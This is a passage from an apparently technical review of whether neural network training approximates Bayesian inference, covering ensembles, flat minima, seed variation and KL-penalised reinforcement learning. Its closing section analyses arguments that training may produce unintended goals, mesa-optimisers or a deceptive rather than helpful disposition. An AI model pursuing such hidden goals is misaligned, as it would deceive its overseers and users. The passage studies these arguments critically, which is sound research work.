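Developers can also try to supply a prior through the starting weights. In pre-pretraining, a network first trains on artificial data, such as strings of matching brackets, meant to teach it structure useful for language. Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining*, found that this extra training helped when 50 or 100 million tokens of natural text followed it, but no longer helped at a billion. A prior's influence should fade in this way as evidence accumulates. But once language training began, the networks lost much of what they had learned from the artificial data, and for the same total compute, repeating 100 million natural tokens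 gave a lower loss than any of the artificial curricula.

### Ensembles as draws from a posterior

If the posterior picture were right, each training run would be a draw from the posterior, and the average prediction of an ensemble of runs would approach the Bayesian posterior predictive as the ensemble grew. Equal weights would be correct because more probable functions would already turn up more often.

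The improvement from averaging is not evidence for this, though. Kim and colleagues average the models' logits, the numbers a network outputs before they are converted to probabilities. Log loss is a convex function of the logits, so the loss of the averaged logits cannot exceed the average loss of the individual models, however those models were produced.

Bayes' rule also requires averaging probabilities, and averaging logits gives a different result. If one model gives a yes-or-no question a 99% chance of yes and another gives it 40%, averaging the probabilities gives about 70%, while averaging the logits gives about 89% because it gives more weight to the more confident prediction.

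In nearly every case, Kim and colleagues got the best ensemble by training each member for twice as many epochs as the best single model, with half the weight decay, so that each member overfitted more. Some difference is reasonable, since a single draw from a posterior usually predicts less well than the most probable parameter setting. But if weight decay represents a prior, it shouldn't depend on how many draws we average.

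The runs also vary for different reasons than samples from a posterior do. Kim and colleagues got most of the benefit by changing only the starting weights, and slightly more by changing only the order of the data, which doesn't affect a posterior. Nobody has shown that either change distributes the runs in proportion to posterior probability.

These runs probably differ in ways that sampling around one checkpoint would miss. When the group averaged the weights of separately pretrained models instead of their predictions, the resulting model performed close to chance. Part of the reason may be trivial, since two networks can compute the same function with their units in a different order. But when models continued training from a shared checkpoint, averaging their weights worked slightly better than ensembling them.

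Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, show which part of the error an ensemble can remove. They study models that learn to combine random features, all trained on the same examples. With $E$ models, the expected squared error is

$$C_{\text{cross}}+\frac{C_{\text{self}}-C_{\text{cross}}}{E}$$

where $C_{\text{self}}$ is the error of one model and $C_{\text{cross}}$ is the average product of two models' errors on the same input. The second term is the variance between models, which averaging reduces. The first includes mistakes that all the models make because they learned from the same limited data, and no number of models removes it. In the case they solve, without noise in the labels and with as many weights as examples, only the variance keeps growing late in training. A larger ensemble can therefore often train for longer before its loss starts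 to rise.

Their language models behaved similarly. On 10 to 100 million unique tokens, the loss of single models was lowest after 9 to 14 epochs and then rose. Averaging reduced this rise. Four models together had a loss 0.16 nats lower than one model of twice the width trained with the same compute.

*q0* (2026) saves many snapshots over hundreds of epochs and learns a weight for each instead of weighting them equally. Some snapshots that predict relatively poorly on their own get a large weight because their errors complement those of the others. Bayes' rule does not take complementary errors into account. Weighting fixed models by their likelihood tends to select just one of them, since a loss difference of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 200,000 nats over 200 million tokens.

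A developer doesn't have to run the whole ensemble to benefit from it. Kim and colleagues trained one model with 300 million weights on a mixture of the original text and text generated by members of an eight-model ensemble. The model reached a loss of 3.36, retaining 83% of the ensemble's improvement. More surprisingly, text generated by a single model with a loss of 3.71 helped a new model of the same size reach 3.44. A Bayesian learner can't learn anything new about the world from samples of its own predictions, so this improvement must come from how networks train.

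### Whether averaging pays only on repeated data

Aitchison predicted that Bayesian methods would help with overfitting and calibration only when data repeat, and expected their importance to decline as datasets grew. Later experiments support his prediction about repeated data, at least for these rough approximations to Bayesian inference.

Baron and colleagues show how much tuned weight decay and ensembles can lower the loss. On 100 million unique tokens, they reproduced the method of *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), which keeps weight decay fixed as models grow. The predicted loss reached a minimum of 3.35 at $10^{19}$ arithmetic operations and then rose with more compute. With tuned weight decay and ensembles, the predicted loss was 3.27 at the same budget and below 3.20 at ten times the budget.

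The other half of the prediction, that the advantage disappears in a single pass, remains mostly untested. Baron and colleagues' runs all lasted at least two epochs, so they include no single-pass comparison. There is some reason to doubt the prediction. Weight decay helped Vyas and colleagues' image classifiers on fresh data, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' small language models continued to disagree across seeds as their training text grew. Averaging models that disagree lowers their loss even if none has overfitted. A lower loss wouldn't refute Aitchison's claim, which is about overfitting and calibration, but it would weaken his advice against using such methods. The advice could still be right, because a developer with unused text may gain more by using the compute for a larger model or a longer run.

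Under Bayes' rule, the benefit of averaging depends on how much evidence there is for each weight, not on how many times the optimiser goes over that evidence, so the number of epochs is probably the wrong criterion for when averaging matters. In a regular model with $d$ parameters and $n$ observations, the average improves on a single posterior draw by about $d/(2n)$ nats per observation. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that is at most about 0.024 nats per token. The formula breaks down for Kim and colleagues' largest model, which had seven weights for every unique token, but in that kind of setting many functions are consistent with the data.

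Chai and Xiong make a similar distinction with $z$, using measured losses. $z$ is 49 for Kim and colleagues' largest model after eight epochs and about 0.1 for the larger Loopie model after four. Gao and colleagues kept the standard weight decay of 0.1. When Kim and colleagues added large amounts of generated text to their 200 million tokens, the best weight decay also returned to 0.1, even though they still repeated the original text 16 times.

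Strong regularisation and ensembles therefore seem most useful when text is scarce relative to the number of weights. Current developers repeat their best data a few times in runs that are long for the size of the model, which puts them much closer to the single-epoch case. If compute continues to grow faster than text and developers use it to build larger models, pretraining will become more like Kim and colleagues' experiments. The networks would then also have more weights than training examples, as they did in the digit experiments behind the posterior picture.

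## Models with equal loss that behave differently

Pretraining loss is an average over ordinary text, so two networks can have the same loss and still differ in how they respond to unusual inputs or to further training. The data then do not determine which of the two a training run will produce.

### Three routes to the same loss

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023) set out to produce models with equal loss that behave differently. They trained models with up to 950 million weights to fill in missing words, a task called masked language modelling. Some of the text came from artificial sources for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. They then tested the models on new classification tasks, either by fine-tuning the whole network or by training a linear probe on its frozen internal features.

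Training for longer after the loss had levelled off raised probe accuracy by another 1.6 and 4.0 percentage points on text from two artificial sources. Accuracy on one task also rose with network size, from 40.4% to 50.5% among models with 9 to 950 million weights, although their losses all lay between 3.204 and 3.208.

The group also changed the training method with the architecture fixed. The adversarial objective in the table is designed to degrade the network's features without changing its loss. Dropout switches off random units during training. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) favours weights for which nearby weights also have low loss. The last column gives the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss in every direction, so a lower number means a flatter region.

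| Training text | Method | Pretraining loss | Accuracy on a new task | Trace of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial grammar | Standard | 3.204 | 55.7% | 8.0 |
| Artificial grammar | Adversarial objective | 3.206 | 50.2% | 19.3 |
| Books | Dropout and weight decay | 1.85 | 62.9% | 24.6 |
| Books | Neither | 1.85 | 60.2% | 34.9 |
| Books | Neither, but with SAM | 1.89 | 62.5% | 22.2 |

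An extreme case is a hypothetical lookup table that outputs the exact probability of every missing word. Its loss is the lowest possible, 3.196, but a probe on its outputs scored 71.2% on a task where the standard model scored 89.9%.

Many of these differences are in how the models compute a function rather than in which function they compute. The best models of the artificial text all gave nearly the true probabilities, so they computed nearly the same function on that text. Predicting which weights will adapt well to a new task would require a posterior over weights, because a prior over functions doesn't distinguish between weights that compute the same function.

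Experimenters also use "equal loss" more loosely than a Bayesian would. To a Bayesian, even a gap of 0.002 nats per prediction is overwhelming evidence after a billion predictions. The experiments therefore show that loss doesn't fully predict later performance, but not that a posterior would give the models similar probability.

### Why training might favour flat regions

Liu and colleagues prove that SGD on fresh data drifts towards flatter weights once it reaches the lowest possible loss. They assume that the weights with this loss form a smooth, connected surface, and that the model gives the true probabilities everywhere on it. Gradients still vary between examples there because text is unpredictable, and the covariance of the minibatch gradient equals the Hessian $H$ divided by the batch size $B$.

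The formula that Qiu, Xiao and colleagues used for loss curves gives an intuition for the drift. Noise raises the average loss by about a quarter of the learning rate $\eta$ times the total noise variance, which here is $\frac{\eta}{4B}\mathrm{Tr}\,H$. Some parts of the valley floor have a smaller penalty than others, and each step moves the weights slightly towards them, by about

$$\frac{\eta^2}{4B}\,\nabla\,\mathrm{Tr}\,H$$

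measured along the floor. The batch-switching experiments of Vyas and colleagues could not have detected this, because all the weights on the floor make the same predictions on training text. The drift is slow, though. Halving the learning rate makes it four times slower, and a batch a thousand times larger makes it a thousand times slower. The theorem also covers only plain SGD at a minimum, which current language models don't reach.

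SGD and a posterior can both favor flat regions, which contain more volume, but they depend on curvature differently. Near a bowl-shaped minimum, volume depends on the product of the curvatures, while SGD's preference in this theorem depends on their sum. For example, a region with curvatures 1 and 1 has the same sum as one with curvatures 1.9 and 0.1, but the second has about 2.3 times the volume.

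In one artificial case, the flattest solution also works off-distribution. A small transformer has to restore a missing bracket in strings with equal numbers of left and right brackets. It can count the brackets or memorise the strings using random features, and both methods reach zero loss. Liu and colleagues prove that the flattest solution counts the brackets. With ten further examples, a network with this solution learns to measure the imbalance of completely random strings with a probability of at least 99.9%. However, training is not guaranteed to find this solution.

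### Later tests of flatness

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested the idea on models that predict the next token. They pretrained models of 20 to 150 million weights with AdamW or SAM and then fine-tuned them. In one setting with 60 million weights, fine-tuning on computer code raised the AdamW model's pretraining loss by 0.5 and the SAM model's by 0.1, although both learned the code equally well. Among models with equal pretraining loss, those trained with SAM still forgot less. When the group applied SAM to the last 50 billion tokens of training for a model with a billion weights, fine-tuning it on mathematics caused 31% less forgetting.

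This result follows almost directly from the definition of flatness. If fine-tuning moves the weights by $\Delta$ from a point where the gradient is near zero, the pretraining loss rises by about $\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$, so less curvature in that direction means less forgetting. The result is weaker evidence that flat networks learn better features.

*Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) draws a similar distinction, based on the flatness of 224 fine-tuned models. Flatness didn't reliably predict performance on the task a model had just learned after controlling for loss, but it did track general ability. Across eight models trained with two optimisers, sharper models tended to score lower on a test of instruction-following (rank correlation −0.71), though the sample is small and the optimisers may differ in other ways.

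In other experiments too, pretraining loss imperfectly predicts performance after fine-tuning. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.709 between the sharpness of models with a billion weights and their performance after fine-tuning. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 worsened one model's pretraining loss from 2.61 to 2.71 but improved its results on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning.

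The best counter-evidence comes from models tested without further training. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 6,000 checkpoints and plotted loss on ordinary text against loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Models trained on the same data lay close to one curve, even when they differed in size, optimiser or architecture. Changing the data moved the curve substantially. This fits the fine-tuning results if models with equal loss give similar answers on average but store their knowledge differently. An average over benchmark questions also can't rule out differences on rare inputs.

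### Runs that differ only in their random seed

A random seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models with ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million weights. Average benchmark scores were similar across seeds. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in their loss.

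Individual answers were much less consistent. On two sets of science questions, agreement between runs settled at a Cohen's κ of about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With four equally common options, this means that two runs choose the same answer on about 62% of questions. Two runs can therefore earn the same score by getting different questions right.

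Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predictions of models from the same collection. The models first became more alike as they learned how common each word is. They then grew apart as they began to use context, even though each kept getting better at predicting text. Later the larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. On rare tokens, the models were further apart at the end of training than at the start. Scale may reduce the disagreement, although the largest models studied had 410 million weights, which is small by current standards.

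Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, found a larger effect on inputs outside the training distribution. They trained 278 small transformers on statements about the geometry of 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. The training data identified the cities only by arbitrary names, so the networks had to infer the map from the statements. They then fine-tuned every network to calculate angles between lines joining cities. The test mixed cities in the Americas with cities elsewhere, which the fine-tuning examples never did.

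The final pretraining losses all fell within a 5% band, while accuracy on the mixed test ranged from 7% to 50%. Only 15 of the 278 networks scored 30% or more, and just two of those were in the tenth with the lowest loss, so selecting networks by loss would hardly have helped. Median accuracy on unmixed examples was 89%, which was little indication that networks would fail on mixed ones. Good results also depended on particular combinations of starting weights and data order. When Yang and Park recombined the two, neither the starting weights nor the data order from a successful network produced good results in new pairings.

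They then trained a poor network to imitate a good one's internal activations, which raised its accuracy on the mixed test from about 7% to 28%. Training it to imitate the good network's outputs on the pretraining text made the two networks' predictions more alike but left its accuracy at 7%. Copying activations also helped in language models with 160 and 410 million weights. A network's predictions on ordinary text are therefore not always enough to tell how it will generalise after fine-tuning.

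This variation is consistent with the posterior picture, because a posterior can spread its probability over many solutions. If training sampled from the posterior, solutions that pass the mixed test would hold about 5% of its probability. Testing that claim would require an independent estimate of how much of the weight space those solutions occupy. The spread limits what we can infer from the most probable solution, because a particular run may return a different one.

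### Whether a posterior would make the same choice

Researchers can also sample networks from a Bayesian posterior and compare their behaviour on unusual inputs with that of networks trained by SGD. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) tried this in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which samples by simulating a particle sliding over the loss surface and is exact if run for long enough. They ran it on 512 specialised processors, and sampling for one small image classifier took as much computation as 60 million epochs of SGD.

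The Bayesian network, averaged over the samples, classified ordinary test images more accurately than SGD did. It did worse than the approximate methods on images corrupted by noise or blur, and worse than even a single SGD network when the corruption was severe.

One reply is that the sampler didn't cover the posterior, so the experiment compared SGD with a faulty approximation to it. The researchers checked coverage by comparing chains that started in different places. The chains agreed well for 91% of the predicted probabilities on test images, but some individual weights had very different distributions in different chains. A sampler that jumps between regions too readily could spend more time in small regions than their volume warrants. Those regions may generalise badly, and the chains could still agree in their predictions.

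The weight-space results do justify some doubt. They are not conclusive, since a chain can harmlessly miss copies of a network that differ only in the order of their units. But there is also an argument that doesn't depend on any sampler. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) consider a pixel that is black in every training image. The network multiplies its value, zero, by some weight $w$, so $w$ has no effect on the likelihood. If the prior treats $w$ as independent of the other weights, then

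$$p(w\mid\text{data})=p(w)$$

The exact posterior leaves $w$ as random as it was before training, so if the pixel is bright in a test image, the network multiplies its value by a random number and passes the result on. But the most probable setting under a Gaussian prior has $w=0$ and ignores the pixel. The posterior has the same problem whenever a combination of inputs is constant in training and changes later. The group reports that on one type of image corruption, the Bayesian average scored 44% and ordinary training 69%, although the Bayesian average was more than 5 points better on clean images.

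SGD does better here because weight decay shrinks $w$ towards zero. Without weight decay, $w$ would receive no gradient and keep its random starting value, much like a draw from the prior. In a language model, the input weights for a vocabulary entry that never occurs in the training text are a close equivalent of $w$. They would keep their prior distribution under Bayes' rule, whereas weight decay would shrink them if the developer applied it to those weights.

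This result depends on the prior, so it doesn't show that SGD is better than Bayesian inference in general. The Bayesian networks became more robust with a different prior that had little variance in the directions that the training data never use. Bayesian inference is guaranteed to do best on average only if the prior is correct, and nobody has reason to think that random network weights generate real images. The argument does show that two procedures can treat the evidence almost identically and still behave differently where there is no evidence.

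### The pretrained network as a prior

Developers usually train a pretrained network further before releasing it, using examples of good answers or reinforcement learning. This training can be very short compared with pretraining. Watts and colleagues fine-tuned on at most 10 million tokens after pretraining on as many as 192 billion. With so little new evidence, the result depends much more on the starting point, which is now the pretrained network rather than random weights. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven of their networks with 14 seeds each, the fine-tuning seed usually mattered far less than the pretraining seed.

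For one type of reinforcement learning, the analogy with a prior is exact. Let $\pi_0(x)$ be the probability that the pretrained model gives to a response $x$, and let $r(x)$ be the reward. Developers often train a new model $\pi$ to maximise

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\pi}[r(x)]-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The second term penalises Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the pretrained model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible model is

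$$\pi^*(x)=\frac1Z\,\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof is short. Substituting $\pi^*$ into the objective gives $J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, which is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$. The pretrained model takes the place of the prior, and $r(x)/\beta$ takes the place of the log likelihood.

Suppose the pretrained model gives one response a probability of 1% and another a probability of one in a million, and the second earns one more unit of reward. With $\beta=0.1$, the extra reward multiplies the odds of the second response relative to the first by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the second becomes 2.2 times as probable as the first. With $\beta=1$, the first would still be about 3,700 times as probable as the second.

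This prior is over responses, whereas the posterior picture needs a prior over functions. The formula applies to each prompt separately and doesn't cover prompts that don't occur in training. Two pretrained networks with identical outputs would have the same target $\pi^*$ on the training prompts. Yang and Park's supervised fine-tuning experiments suggest that two such networks could still generalise differently.

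Training in practice also departs from the formula. Nobody computes $\pi^*$ directly. The model generates responses and learns from their rewards, so it can't learn from a response it never produces. A response with a probability of $10^{-12}$ could dominate $\pi^*$ if its reward were high enough, but 10 million samples from the pretrained model would have about a one in 100,000 chance of including it. Developers also stop training early, and *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping at a chosen KL divergence.

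Some developers leave out the penalty. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) describes a model for science and mathematics that was trained without it, partly because a second copy of the model wouldn't fit in the memory of the developers' two processors. Without the penalty, the optimum puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward, however improbable they were at first. The pretrained model can still affect which solution training reaches. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning on a model's own responses tends to reach solutions with a small KL divergence from the original model, while supervised fine-tuning can end up much further away.

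*Scaling Up RL* (2025) keeps the penalty but periodically replaces $\pi_0$ with a recent version of the model being trained. If each stage reached its optimum, $m$ stages with the same reward would give

$$\pi^*(x)\propto\pi_0(x)\,e^{m\,r(x)/\beta}$$

Ten stages would therefore weaken the original prior as much as dividing $\beta$ by ten. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account doesn't explain some regularities in real training, such as why reward grows roughly linearly with the square root of the divergence from the original model. The formula describes what the objective rewards, but it describes the model a developer ends up with less reliably.

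### Inferring goals from volume or simplicity

Some arguments about which goals a model has learned start from how easily a network could represent each one. Suppose two functions predict the training text equally well, but one of them pursues an unintended goal in situations the text never covers. If random weights compute that function a thousand times as often as the other, then on this reasoning training is a thousand times as likely to produce it. evhub argues in the same way that we should expect mesa-optimisers, but uses a function's simplicity instead of how often random weights compute it.

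The argument depends on the premise that, among functions that fit the training data equally well, training finds each one with probability proportional to its prior probability. This applies the posterior picture to off-distribution behaviour, where it has the least support. Mingard and colleagues compared functions only on ordinary test images, so their results don't show whether training follows the prior on off-distribution ones.

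The black-pixel argument gives a clear case in which the premise fails. The data don't constrain the weight, so its posterior equals its prior, but a standard training method sets it near zero. Liu and colleagues also found that changing the training method can alter how a network generalises while barely changing its loss. A volume calculation that ignores the optimiser would miss both effects.

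How much this matters depends on the size of the claimed advantage. If one goal had a 20-bit advantage in volume, as in the earlier example of a rarely tested behaviour, a moderate bias in the optimiser could reverse the conclusion. A moderate bias could not overturn an advantage of a million bits, but even that advantage might not matter if the optimiser never found the function. In the sparse parity problem, the posterior can put nearly all its probability on the right function while gradient descent still does no better than chance. A goal that is simple to describe may likewise be hard to learn through small improvements.

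Post-training complicates the inference further. The volume of random weights can affect a released model only through the pretrained network, which later training changes. If the reward distinguishes between two goals, the relevant odds are the ones the pretrained network assigns to the corresponding behaviour, adjusted by the reward. If the reward doesn't distinguish between them, the outcome depends on the network's internal features and how fine-tuning alters them, which a count of random weights doesn't measure.

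These problems apply equally to reassuring arguments, such as the claim that a helpful disposition is simpler than a deceptive one and therefore more likely. Simplicity is still some evidence, because random networks are far more likely to compute some functions than others, and trained networks partly share that bias. But in the comparison by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, the training data affected generalisation far more than the architecture or optimiser did. So what a model's training text and rewards contain about a behaviour is probably a better predictor of that behaviour than the volume of weight space that could produce it.

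Researchers could test the premise by training hundreds of small networks on data that fit two different goals and counting how often each goal appears in situations the data don't cover. They could then compare the counts with estimates of the volume corresponding to each goal. Yang and Park's 278 networks already provide such counts for the ability to combine two parts of a map. Measuring the volumes is harder, because the local samplers discussed earlier can't compare distant solutions.
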